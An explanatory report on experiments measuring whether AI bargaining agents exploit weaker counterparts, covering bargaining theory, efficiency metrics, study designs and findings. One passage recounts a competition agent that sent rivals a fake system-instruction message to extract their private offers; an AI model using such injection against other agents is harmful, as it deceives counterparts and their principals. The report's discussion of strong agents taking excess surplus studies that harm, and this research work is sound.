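# How bargaining AI agents treat weaker counterparts, and what exploitation costs both sides together

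## Bargaining basics and what makes a counterpart weak

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from a deal try to settle its terms. Suppose a seller would accept at least $40 for a second-hand bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so both want to trade. But every extra dollar on the price moves a dollar from the buyer to the seller, so the price determines how they split the $60 gain. Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties share an interest in co-operating but disagree about how to do it.

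Firms and consumers now hand some of this haggling to AI agents, programs that use a large language model to exchange offers and messages on someone's behalf. The person or firm an agent negotiates for is its *principal*, and the other party is its *counterpart*. The counterpart may be a person or another agent, and may be the much weaker party. Researchers have begun to run experiments on whether agents exploit that weakness, and whether doing so leaves the two sides with less in total.

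### What a deal is worth

The seller's $40 and the buyer's $100 are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. A party's *surplus* is how much better off it is with a deal than without one. At a price of p dollars, the seller's surplus is p − 40 and the buyer's is 100 − p. Their sum, called the *joint gain*, is $60 at any price because p cancels out.

A reservation value depends partly on a party's *outside option*, meaning what it can get elsewhere if the talks fail. If another buyer has already offered $55, the seller has no reason to take less than $55 here, and this pair can gain only $45 in total by trading. Experimenters often exclude outside options. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of negotiating agents, describes each negotiator by a reservation value, an outside option, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory,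 neutral or aggressive), but sets the outside option to zero for both sides in the price negotiations it runs.

A negotiation that ends without a deal is an *impasse*, and it leaves both parties with a surplus of zero. The *joint loss* is the best joint gain possible in a negotiation minus the joint gain the parties achieved. Three ways the bicycle talks might end:

| Outcome | Seller's surplus | Buyer's surplus | Joint gain | Joint loss |
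|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $70 | $30 | $30 | $60 | $0 |
| Sale at $95 | $55 | $5 | $60 | $0 |
| Impasse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $60 |

Economists call an outcome *Pareto efficient* if no alternative would make one party better off without hurting another. The sale at $95 is lopsided but Pareto efficient, because the buyer could only do better at the seller's expense. The impasse is inefficient, because any price between $40 and $100 would have left both better off.

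Some impasses are correct, though. If a seller wants at least $100 and a buyer will pay at most $40, any sale destroys $60 of value and leaves at least one side worse off than no deal. Zhang and colleagues therefore score such cases separately and count each agreement as an error.

Muthoo says that a theory of bargaining has to explain both the distribution of the outcome (who gets what) and its efficiency (how much there is in total). Moving the price from $70 to $95 changes the distribution but not the total. A seller who holds out for $95 and loses the sale changes both. Muthoo points out that delay also reduces the total, since a wage agreement reached after a long strike doesn't recover the lost production.

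### One price or several issues

When parties bargain only over price, the total they divide is fixed once they agree to trade, and negotiation researchers call this *distributive* bargaining. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems*, contrast it with *integrative* bargaining, which normally covers more than one issue and lets the parties trade concessions across them. The survey includes datasets of both kinds for machine negotiators. One holds 6,682 dialogues in which a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of an item on a classified-ads site. In another, campsite neighbours with different priorities divide packages of food, water and firewood.

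Adding a second issue to the bicycle sale can create extra value. Suppose that delivery tonight would cost the seller $5 and is worth $25 to the buyer. With delivery included, the seller needs at least $45 and the buyer will pay up to $125, so the joint gain rises from $60 to $80. A seller who bargains hard on price but never raises delivery might sell the bicycle for $90, which leaves a surplus of $50 for the seller and $10 for the buyer. Selling at $100 with delivery would have given the seller $55 and the buyer $25, so both would have been better off, even though the seller's share of the joint gain would have been smaller.

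A multi-issue negotiation can end in a deal and still leave the parties with less combined value than they could have had. In a single-price negotiation, apart from losses caused by delay, the parties lose joint value only if they miss a deal they should have made or make one they should not have.

### The Nash bargaining solution as a benchmark

To say that an agent took *too much*, one needs some idea of what it should have taken. The most familiar candidate comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed that the parties settle on the deal that maximises the product of their two surpluses:

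maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the parties' payoffs from the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs if they fail to agree. For the bicycle the product is (p − 40) × (100 − p). A price of $60 gives 20 × 40 = 800, and a price of $90 gives 50 × 10 = 500. The peak is at $70, where the product is 30 × 30 = 900. (The derivative, 140 − 2p, is zero at p = 70.)

Nash derived the product rule from four conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. The deal should be efficient. If the situation is symmetric, the parties should gain equally. The units used to measure each party's payoff should not affect the deal. And removing deals the parties would not have chosen should not change the one they choose. Only the product rule satisfies all four.

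Nash also assumed that both bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed of each other's preferences. Hardly any real pair fits that description, which is partly why the rule is useful as a benchmark. It gives the terms that equals would reach, so a deal's distance from those terms can indicate the effect of inequality. An experimenter who assigned the reservation values can also compute those terms exactly. Nash offered the rule as a prediction, but it can also be read as prescribing a compromise, as an arbitrator would. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes these two readings. Anyone who uses $70 as the *fair* price has adopted the second.

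Other rules could also be called fair. The egalitarian rule gives each party the same gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained. For the bicycle, both give a price of $70, as the Nash solution does. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of payoffs, so it doesn't favour any price here, since every price yields a total of $60.

When people trade several goods without money, the rules can lead to different deals. In an example of Nash's, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each good has a numerical value to each man. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives everything except the hat, which gains Bill 12 points and Jack 5. Bill gives up the ball even though he values it at 2 and Jack values it at only 1. If we treat the points as comparable,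 the sum-maximising deal leaves the ball with Bill and raises the total gain from 17 to 18. An equal-gains rule would instead lower the total to 13.5. Jack would keep his knife with probability 7/8, decided by lot, and each man would gain 6.75 on average. With money, all three rules can lead to the same deal. If a point were worth a dollar, the two could make the sum-maximising trades and use cash to split the $18 gain, so that each gained $9.

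In experiments without side payments, a small joint loss can result from an even split rather than from hard bargaining. Who counts as a victim also depends partly on the benchmark, because each benchmark takes some weaknesses as given. Under Nash's rule, a seller desperate enough to accept $10 for the bicycle would get $55 instead of $70, and that price would count as fair. Nash's rule also gives less to a more cautious party. In Kıbrıs's example of a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country that wants a high tariff, the Nash tariff falls from 0.5 to 0.33 when the candidate becomes more risk-averse, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff falls only to 0.38.

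A weighted version of Nash's rule puts an exponent on each side's surplus to represent bargaining power. A weight of two-thirds on the seller gives a bicycle price of $80. Because suitable weights can produce any price in the range, the weighted rule is better for describing power than for judging its use. *Exploitation* therefore means taking more than an explicitly stated fair benchmark because the counterpart is weaker. It may or may not cause a joint loss.

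### Kinds of weakness

A counterpart can be weak in five main ways. It may be less capable, less informed, under more pressure to settle (through impatience or a poor outside option), more naive, or a person facing an agent that does not tire. Experimenters use quite different methods to create these weaknesses.

The most obvious weakness is lower capability, where the counterpart runs on a less able model. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues vary capability along a scale, using each model's rating on LMArena (a site where people vote between pairs of chatbot answers) and the amount of reasoning text a model may produce. Anthropic's *Project Deal* varied capability in a market for real belongings. Participants described what they wanted to sell and how they liked to negotiate, and Claude agents traded for them in four parallel markets. Two markets ran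 entirely on Opus, a larger Claude model, and two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku.

A capable negotiator can still lack information. A buyer who learns that the seller would accept $40 can offer $41 and wait, and the seller may well take it, not knowing that the buyer would pay $100. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) studies buyers and sellers who bargain under incomplete information, while *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gives one agent an advantage by telling it its counterpart's preferences. A negotiator may also know less about the goods, as in Muthoo's example of a house sale where the seller knows whether the house is sound and the buyer does not.

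Impatience hurts even a party who knows everything and reasons perfectly. The standard model is Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game, summarised by Kıbrıs, in which the parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Suppose that the bicycle seller proposes first and that a deal one round later is worth 99% as much to the seller but only 90% as much to the buyer. The seller then offers just enough that the buyer gains nothing by waiting. The seller gets about $55 of the $60, at a price of roughly $95. If the figure were 99% for both, the price would be almost exactly $70, and as both become perfectly patient, the division approaches Nash's.

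A poor outside option puts a party under the same pressure to settle as impatience does, but its effect depends on how the talks can end. Suppose the seller has a standing offer of $60 from someone else. Muthoo argues that if the two would otherwise settle at $70, this offer changes nothing, because a threat to leave for $60 is not credible. An offer of $80 would raise the price to $80. If instead the talks might collapse by accident, even a small fallback raises the price the seller can expect. A seller with $60 to fall back on, facing a buyer with nothing, can expect about $80. Two experiments that vary the outside option may therefore find different effects without either being wrong.

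A counterpart can also be weak because it is naive. It may believe what it reads, reveal its limit when asked, or concede on a schedule that anyone could spot. In a competition described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one entrant's agent sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked them to list their offers from opening to best and final, and promised that the answers would stay private. The trick got opposing agents to disclose private information, and the agent that used it claimed a good deal of value. An agent need not be a weak model to fall for this. Scripted counterparts make naivety easier to control. In TERMS-Bench, experimenters can choose whether a simulated negotiator's wording reveals its true stance while holding its reservation value fixed.

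Finally, the counterpart may be a person. People get tired and have other things to do, whereas an agent loses very little by going another round. An agent can also prepare on a scale that people cannot. The winner of the competition worked through its objectives and walk-away thresholds before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), one of the smaller number of studies with human players, compares people with language models and with Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

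Each study varies one or two of these weaknesses and fixes or ignores the rest, so we cannot simply add their results together. Suppose a strong model takes $10 more than the benchmark from a weak one when both have the same time and the same fallback. We cannot infer from that figure what the strong model would take from a buyer who needs the bicycle tonight. We also could not add a separate $10 for credulity, because the weak model may have conceded partly because it was credulous, and we would be counting the same money twice. The weaknesses also affect the total differently. An impatient buyer tends to settle quickly at a bad price, which leaves the $60 intact, but a buyer who cannot tell whether the bicycle is sound may refuse to settle, and then the seller loses too.

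## How experiments separate individual gain from joint loss

Researchers pair a strong agent with a weak one to measure how much the strong agent gains from the mismatch and how much the pair loses in total. They run each pairing many times because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same two agents may agree on $85 for a bicycle in one run and fail to reach a deal in the next. They then average the results and compare them with the averages for another pairing.

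### Gains, losses and the agreement rate

The *agreement rate* is the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal. Since an impasse leaves a party with nothing,

average surplus = agreement rate × average surplus per completed deal

Zhang and colleagues split each agent's score in TERMS-Bench into the agreement rate and the surplus per deal, using only negotiations in which a worthwhile deal is possible. Hard bargaining tends to raise the surplus per deal but lower the agreement rate, so we need both to judge whether it benefits the agent.

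In the bicycle example, the seller will accept no less than $40 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. Suppose two equally able agents agree 95% of the time, always at $70, while a strong seller facing a weak buyer agrees only 80% of the time, but at $85.

| Average per negotiation | Equal agents | Strong seller, weak buyer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's surplus | $28.50 | $36.00 | +$7.50 |
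| Buyer's surplus | $28.50 | $12.00 | −$16.50 |
| Joint gain | $57.00 | $48.00 | −$9.00 |
| Joint loss | $3.00 | $12.00 | +$9.00 |

The buyer loses $16.50, but the seller gains only $7.50. Neither side gets the remaining $9, because more talks fail.

The seller bears most of the cost of those failures because it earns more from each sale. If the mismatched pair still agreed 95% of the time at $85, the seller would average $42.75 and the buyer $14.25. The drop to 80% costs the seller $6.75 and the buyer $2.25. The seller still makes $45 per deal, so its average beats the equal pair's $28.50 as long as the agreement rate stays above 28.5/45, or about 63%. A seller that cared only about its own surplus would therefore prefer this tactic to the $70 price until the joint loss reached $22.

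### What completed deals leave out

Now suppose the researcher leaves out the impasses and averages only the completed sales. Equal agents get $30 each, while in the mismatched pair the seller gets $45 and the buyer gets $15. Both pairs appear to gain $60 together, so the averages no longer show the joint loss. The seller's advantage also looks twice as large as it was, at $15 instead of $7.50.

The error gets worse when the buyers differ. Suppose half would pay $100 for the bicycle and half would pay only $80. A seller who asks $70 sells to everyone, for an average joint gain of $50. A seller who insists on $85 sells only to the first group, for a joint gain of $60 per sale. The tougher seller's average joint gain over all negotiations is $30, but counting only completed deals makes it seem to create value.

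Some researchers compare only the cases that every pairing completed. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated but Risky Game*, comparing strong and weak agents on 39 negotiations over consumer goods. This makes the price comparison fairer, because every pairing bargains over the same goods. It also removes every case in which a mismatch led to an impasse, so the comparison can't measure that part of the joint loss.

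However, researchers need to exclude negotiations in which failing to agree was the right outcome. In some of that study's negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so an agreement rate that includes them is a poor guide to joint loss.

### Shares, delay and fairness

A party's *surplus share* is its surplus divided by the joint gain. At $85 the bicycle seller's share is 45/60, or 75%. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, a set of business-school bargaining exercises for language models, use this measure and note that it has no value when the joint gain is zero. An impasse therefore has no surplus share at all, and researchers need a separate measure of the total:

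joint efficiency = joint gain achieved ÷ best joint gain possible

Joint efficiency is 57/60, or 95%, for the equal agents and 80% for the mismatched pair. When price is the only issue and every deal is worth making, joint efficiency, averaged over repeated talks on the same item, equals the agreement rate. With more issues, the two can differ. If delivery is available and the best possible joint gain is $80, a pair that always agrees but never discusses delivery has an agreement rate of 100% but gains only $60 of the $80, a joint efficiency of 75%.

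Neither figure registers how long the talks took. To include delay, researchers can multiply the surplus from a deal by a discount for each round after the first:

time-discounted surplus = δ^(t − 1) × surplus

Here t is the round in which the parties agree, and δ is the fraction of value that survives one more round. Suppose δ is 0.98. Agents who settle at $70 in round 2 each get a discounted surplus of $29.40. If a hard-bargaining seller instead gets $85 in round 10, the seller's discounted surplus is about $37.50 and the buyer's is about $12.50. The joint gain is then about $50 instead of $58.80, even though both pairs reach a deal.

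δ should reflect what delay costs the principal, which agents may not take into account. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, separates the principal's cost of delay from the agent's *strategic patience*, which the principal can choose when deploying the agent. Removing the discounting instructions from the prompts left the main results intact but made the bargaining longer. An agent that hasn't been told about the cost of waiting may therefore waste much of the joint gain while appearing to negotiate well.

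To decide whether a party took too much, researchers compare its share with a benchmark:

exploitation index = share obtained ÷ fair share

The Nash solution for the bicycle gives each side 50%, so a seller who gets $85 has an index of 1.5. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues use the Nash solution as the benchmark when agents divide items or negotiate diplomatic accords. When the agents decide which shared projects to fund, the benchmark is *Lindahl cost sharing*, in which each party contributes according to how much it values the project.

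An index based on shares measures how lopsided the agreed terms were, but it leaves out impasses, so the seller's index is 1.5 whether the pair agree 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Dividing the seller's average surplus, including impasses, by the $30 it would get from a certain sale at the fair price gives 1.2 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Asking for the lopsided terms therefore earned the seller more than a certain fair sale would have in the first case, and less in the second.

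A high index also doesn't establish exploitation, since a seller that gets 75% from every buyer is equally tough on strong and weak ones. To find out whether weakness matters, researchers have to vary which agents bargain with each other.

### Choosing who faces whom

The simplest arrangement, called *self-play* or mirror-play, puts the same model on both sides. It can show how much joint gain a model finds when it negotiates with a copy of itself, but not exploitation, because there is no capability gap. It is also a poor guide to mixed pairings. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the behavior of a provider's models in self-play doesn't carry over directly to negotiations with another provider's models.

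In *cross-play*, researchers take a pool of models and make each one negotiate with the others. A careful version goes as follows:

1. Fix the scenario, the reservation values and the instructions for each role.
2. Put model A in the seller's role and model B in the buyer's, and run the negotiation several times.
3. Swap the roles and repeat, alternating which side speaks first.
4. Do the same for every other pair of models.

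Cross-play measures what happens when particular models meet, including how often they fail to agree, but it is less good at explaining why. If A gets $85 from B, A may have pushed hard, B may have given in at the first counter-offer, or both. Zhang and colleagues object to ranking agents this way because the counterpart is a model with unknown tendencies, so the score mixes the agent's skill with the counterpart's behaviour. Strong and weak models from different companies have also had different training, which may explain a gap between their results.

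*Scripted counterparts* remove the first of these problems. The researcher writes a program that decides when to concede, accept or leave, and every agent faces the same program. In TERMS-Bench, each agent plays the same 1,800 episodes. Apart from chance, any difference in the terms they get must come from the agents. The researcher also knows the counterpart's hidden limit and decision rule, so they can calculate how well the best possible strategy would have done against it.

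The measured joint loss depends partly on how the buyer is scripted. If the buyer never walks out and eventually accepts any price below $100, a seller can demand $95 at no risk, and hard bargaining appears harmless. If the buyer instead leaves after three offers above $80, the same tactic always ends in an impasse. Scripted experiments can measure how an agent treats a known type of counterpart, but not how often real counterparts of that type would refuse.

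Another approach is to repeat the sale with a different seller's model, keeping the bicycle, the limits, the instructions and the counterpart the same. If a strong seller gets $85 where a weak seller got $70, the $15 difference is the effect of the model on that sale, subject to random variation.

Researchers can't easily have the same two people negotiate afresh, because people remember the first negotiation when they begin the second. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, avoided this problem by using twins. Each participant went through a series of one-on-one negotiations, and the participant's twin went through the same series with the twins of those counterparts. Every pair therefore had a near-copy with no memory of the original talks. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality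 Engineering with AI Agents*, point out that an AI agent can start each negotiation with no memory of the last one, which lets researchers test every combination of two parties' characteristics. This works only if the researcher starts a fresh session each time, since an agent with a saved record of past deals would have the same problem as a person.

Changing one seller's model shows how much that seller gains when no one else changes their behavior. In a market, other traders may respond, and a seller who gets $85 from a buyer may have taken that customer from another seller. The parallel markets in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which had different mixes of models, partly address this problem.

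Researchers can also assign models to people at random within a market. Without random assignment, the people who choose the stronger agent may also own better goods or give tougher instructions, and researchers comparing earnings would wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to the agent. Random assignment balances the differences on average, so researchers can measure how much better off a person is with the strong agent *while others have the weak one*.

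A strong agent's effect on its own user's gain isn't the same as its effect on the joint gain. Suppose two buyers each value the only bicycle for sale at $100, and the buyer with the strong agent gets it for $70. That buyer gains $30 and the other gains nothing, so the strong agent looks as if it were worth $30. But if both buyers had strong agents, one would still go without a bicycle, and at the same price their combined gain would still be $30. To measure the effect on the joint gain, researchers have to randomise whole markets, giving some mostly strong agents and others a mixture, and then compare the totals.

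### Telling a hard bargainer from an easy counterpart

Cross-play produces a table with one result for each pairing and role. Psychologists use similar tables to study, for instance, how much each member of a group likes every other member, and they have a standard way of analysing them. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2020), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, describe the *social relations model*, which splits each judgement into an overall mean, an effect of the person judging, an effect of the person judged, and whatever is particular to the two of them. For repeated negotiations it becomes

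y_ij = mean + actor effect (i) + partner effect (j) + pair effect (ij) + error

where y_ij is what agent i gets from agent j in one negotiation. The *actor effect* is how much more or less than average i gets from everybody. The *partner effect* is how much more or less than average everybody gets from j. The *pair effect* is what i gets from j beyond what those two tendencies predict, and the error is random variation from one run to the next. Researchers who run each pairing only once can't separate the pair effect from the error.

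Suppose that three agents, X, Y and Z, each negotiate many times with strong and weak counterparts, and get these percentage shares of the surplus:

| Agent | Against strong counterparts | Against weak counterparts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Z | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Y | 50 | 75 | 25 |

Weak counterparts concede 10 points more than strong ones to both X and Z, which is a partner effect. X gets 10 points more than Z from both strong and weak counterparts. This is an actor effect, and it means that X bargains harder than Z, but not selectively. Y does no better than Z against strong counterparts, but it gets 25 points more from weak counterparts than from strong ones. Subtracting the 10-point partner effect leaves 15 points of *selective exploitation*.

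A league table would not show this. It would put X first, with an average share of 65, and Y second, with 62.5. The ranking formula in *PieArena* gives each model a single skill score and adjusts for the role it played and for who spoke first. That makes sense for a ranking, but the formula has no pair effect to capture how a model does against a particular opponent. If the *PieArena* pool included an agent like Y, its extra 15 points would go partly into its general skill score and partly into the error.

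The size of the pair effect depends on the comparison group. If we fit the model to all three agents, Y's own results raise the average difference between weak and strong counterparts from 10 points to 15. Y then stands out by only 10 points, although its behaviour is the same. A pool of only agents like Y would show no pair effects, because every agent would take 25 points more from weak counterparts and we would attribute the gap to the counterparts. Scripted counterparts and agents with known tactics help by providing a fixed baseline.

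Even a clear pair effect doesn't prove that an agent changed its behaviour. Y might open with a higher demand when it notices that its counterpart is weak, or it might tell everyone the same bluff, which only weak models believe. Both could produce the same outcomes. Research on people gives some reason to measure behaviour and outcomes separately. In the twins study, Elfenbein and colleagues found that pair effects explained more of the variation in economic outcomes than individual differences did. But *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, a study in which groups of four took turns negotiating with one another, found extensive actor effects in how people behaved. People may behave much the same with everyone and still get results that depend heavily on their counterpart. To establish that Y bargains harder against the weak, a researcher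 also has to compare the offers and messages it sends to weak and strong counterparts, preferably at the same stage of the talks.

The same model can separate individual gain from joint loss, provided that y measures surplus in dollars and counts an impasse as zero. Adding up what the two parties get, and leaving out the error, gives

joint gain = 2 × mean + (i's actor effect + i's partner effect) + (j's actor effect + j's partner effect) + both pair effects

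Suppose a model gets $4 more than average while its counterparts get $10 less than average. Its presence then lowers the joint gain by $6. If its counterparts got only $4 less, the model would shift money to itself without reducing the total. Percentage shares can't distinguish these cases because the two sides' shares always add up to 100, whatever the size of the joint gain.

### Common faults

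If each model plays only one role, an experiment can't separate the model's advantage from the role's. Suppose that model P always sells and gets 60% of the surplus, while model Q always buys and gets 40%. P looks stronger by 20 points. If the researcher then swaps the roles and each gets 50%, P's average is 55% and Q's is 45%, so half of the original gap came from being the seller. One test in *PieArena* has this fault. Zhu and colleagues had students bargain with GPT-5 over the price of a property, and the students always sold while the model always bought, so an advantage for the model could partly be an advantage for buyers. The main analysis also used only negotiations that ended in a deal. In a later exercise about a job offer, the students played both roles.

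In the consumer-market study, Zhu and colleagues told sellers to aim for the highest possible price and buyers for the lowest. Principals could realistically give these instructions, but a seller agent that takes most of the surplus from a weak buyer may just be following them. TERMS-Bench gives an agent a limit it must not cross and leaves the rest of its bargaining style open. A stronger test would run the same pairings under several instructions, including one to reach a fair deal, and check whether the gap between weak and strong counterparts persists.

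Impasses are especially easy to miss in small samples. A pair of agents that agrees 80% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of agreeing in all of six runs, and so of appearing to have no joint loss. In the bicycle example, a researcher needs a little over 70 negotiations per pairing to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in agreement rate from 95% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level.

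Selective exploitation is harder still to detect, because measuring it means comparing two differences, and the noise in all four averages adds up. Suppose an agent's share varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 12 runs behind each average, a measured gap of 15 points has a standard error of about 11.5, so it could easily be chance. With 100 runs, the standard error is 4. In *PieArena*, each pair of models met 12 times in each scenario, six times in each role. Since each model faced a dozen others in three scenarios, its overall average rests on more than 400 negotiations. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence about which models do well in general than about how one model treats another.

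Every measure of surplus depends on what the item is worth to each side. For the consumer-market study, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the sellers' costs from retail prices and product details. A sample entry lists a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and a cost of $21,596, exactly 80% of that price. If the car sells for $25,000, the seller's profit is $3,404, but if the true cost were $23,000, the profit would be only $2,000. Such an error would distort any claim about the size of the seller's gain, though it would not affect a comparison of prices between two agents. The buyers had a budget, which limits what they can spend but doesn't show what the car is worth to them. Without that value, the buyer's surplus and the joint gain can't be calculated.

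In most bargaining games, experimenters decide how much each outcome is worth to each side, so they can calculate the best possible joint gain exactly, but only for preferences they made up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring assumes people can express what they want in points and add the points up across issues, which many people find difficult. In markets for real belongings, the values are real, but experimenters depend on what owners report. If a bicycle's owner reports a minimum price of $40 but would have taken $30, a sale at $35 is recorded as a $5 loss when the owner actually gained $5.

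## What stronger models take from weaker ones

When a strong language model bargains with a weak one, the strong one usually gets the larger share. Researchers have found this in invented games, in simulated sales of cars and houses, and in a market where people traded their own belongings. The size of the advantage varies widely, and only some of the experiments can show whether the two sides together also ended up with less.

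### Rating capability with Elo

To claim that stronger models get more, researchers need a measure of strength that doesn't come from the negotiations themselves. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues use the ratings that models earn in LMArena's head-to-head votes. These are Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, an Elo rating expresses a player's underlying strength, γ, on a logarithmic scale:

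rating = 400 × log₁₀(γ)

The chance that i beats j is i's share of their combined strength, γ_i ÷ (γ_i + γ_j). A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival, and one with a 400-point lead should win ten out of eleven. Only the gap matters, so adding 50 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

LMArena ratings come from people judging answers to their own questions, which a model can answer well without knowing how to haggle. If the ratings still predict bargaining results, general ability carries over to bargaining. But a rating gap may also partly reflect which model writes more pleasantly, so it is only a rough measure of the reasoning a negotiator needs.

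Zhang and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or chose shared projects to fund (*participatory budgeting*). The researchers varied the agents' capability, how much their interests conflicted, and how many took part, up to ten.

The fair benchmark is the Nash solution for items and treaties, and Lindahl cost sharing for budgeting. In the budgeting game, exploitation means getting someone else to pay too much of a shared bill. Suppose a bicycle shed costs $600 and is worth $900 to one neighbour and $300 to another. Under Lindahl's rule, the first pays $450 and the second pays $150. If the first neighbour's agent talks the second into paying $250, the second still gains $50, but that is $100 less than under the benchmark.

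### Larger totals and larger shares

As capability rose, the agents came closer to the best possible joint gain, and the stronger agents extracted more surplus from the weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues find that the shift from fair to exploitative play already falls within the capability range of current frontier models.

A weaker party can gain from the first of these effects and lose from the second. Take the bicycle sale with delivery, where the best possible joint gain is $80. Suppose two weak agents manage only 70% of that, or $56, and split it evenly. Each gets $28. Now replace one of them with a strong agent that raises joint efficiency to 90%, so that the pair has $72 to divide:

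| Strong agent's share | Strong side's surplus | Weak side's surplus | Weak side's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $36.00 | $36.00 | +$8.00 |
| 60% | $43.20 | $28.80 | +$0.80 |
| 65% | $46.80 | $25.20 | −$2.80 |

When the strong agent takes 60%, the weak side is still slightly better off than with a weak counterpart. At 65%, the weak side is worse off, although the pair has gained $16 in total. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement.

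The type of game also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining stayed more stable under capability gaps than the other two games did. But in a Princeton thesis on the same kinds of game, dated April 2026, they report the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and diplomatic accords. Both findings could be right if strong agents take more than a fair share in treaties at any gap but don't take much more as the gap widens. The two reports may also cover different sets of runs. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that treaties are safe.

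In participatory budgeting, poor coordination limited the results more than exploitation did when money was scarce. If one agent puts its money into a shed and the other into a repair stand, both projects may get too little to go ahead, and both sides then lose even though neither exploited the other.

More conflict between the agents' interests lowered their total payoff in the thesis experiments. That makes sense, because agents who compete for the same things have fewer concessions to trade. Zhang and colleagues also found that at high levels of conflict, greater capability no longer helped consistently, and a higher-rated model could do worse than a lower-rated one. Preliminary evidence suggests that with more than two agents, capability advantages could persist or even grow, partly through coalitions and partly through *focal points*, which are outcomes that everyone expects everyone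 else to settle on.

### The price of a weaker agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues measured the gap in prices. They had nine models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families bargain over 50 products across electronics, vehicles and real estate. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Each pair bargained over each product five times, with a different budget for the buyer each time. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated cost.

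To measure the effect of a mismatch, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 14 billion parameters) as the weak ones. They compared the seven pairings on the 39 cases that all of them had completed. The last column below shows how much each pairing's average payment differs from the average when both agents are strong.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
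|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.9% |

(Zhu and colleagues print a 2.09% increase for both GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, but the dollar amounts they give imply 2.2% for Qwen.)

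Buyers with weak agents paid roughly 2% more, and sellers with weak agents received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' figure is the fall in what buyers paid, which is the sellers' revenue, but Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit, as does Stanford HAI's article about the study, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. Profit must have fallen by a larger percentage, because the sellers' costs stayed the same.

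For example, if a product has a retail price of $100 and a cost of $80, the same ratio as for the Toyota Camry in the dataset, then at the average discounts in the table DeepSeek-R1 would sell it to a copy of itself for $93.89, a profit of $13.89. GPT-3.5 would sell it for $82.65, a profit of $2.65. The price is 12% lower, but the profit is 81% lower. The buyers' 2% also looks small partly because it is a percentage of the whole price. It would be higher as a percentage of their surplus, but we can't calculate that without knowing what the products were worth to them.

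Zhu and colleagues also compared six sizes of one company's model, Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers, whether they faced one another or DeepSeek-R1. This is better evidence that capability itself matters than a comparison across companies, although all the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

Anthropic also found price differences when agents traded real goods. For *Project Deal*, in December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them again. In some markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5. In the two mixed markets, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants later exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus markets,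 where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

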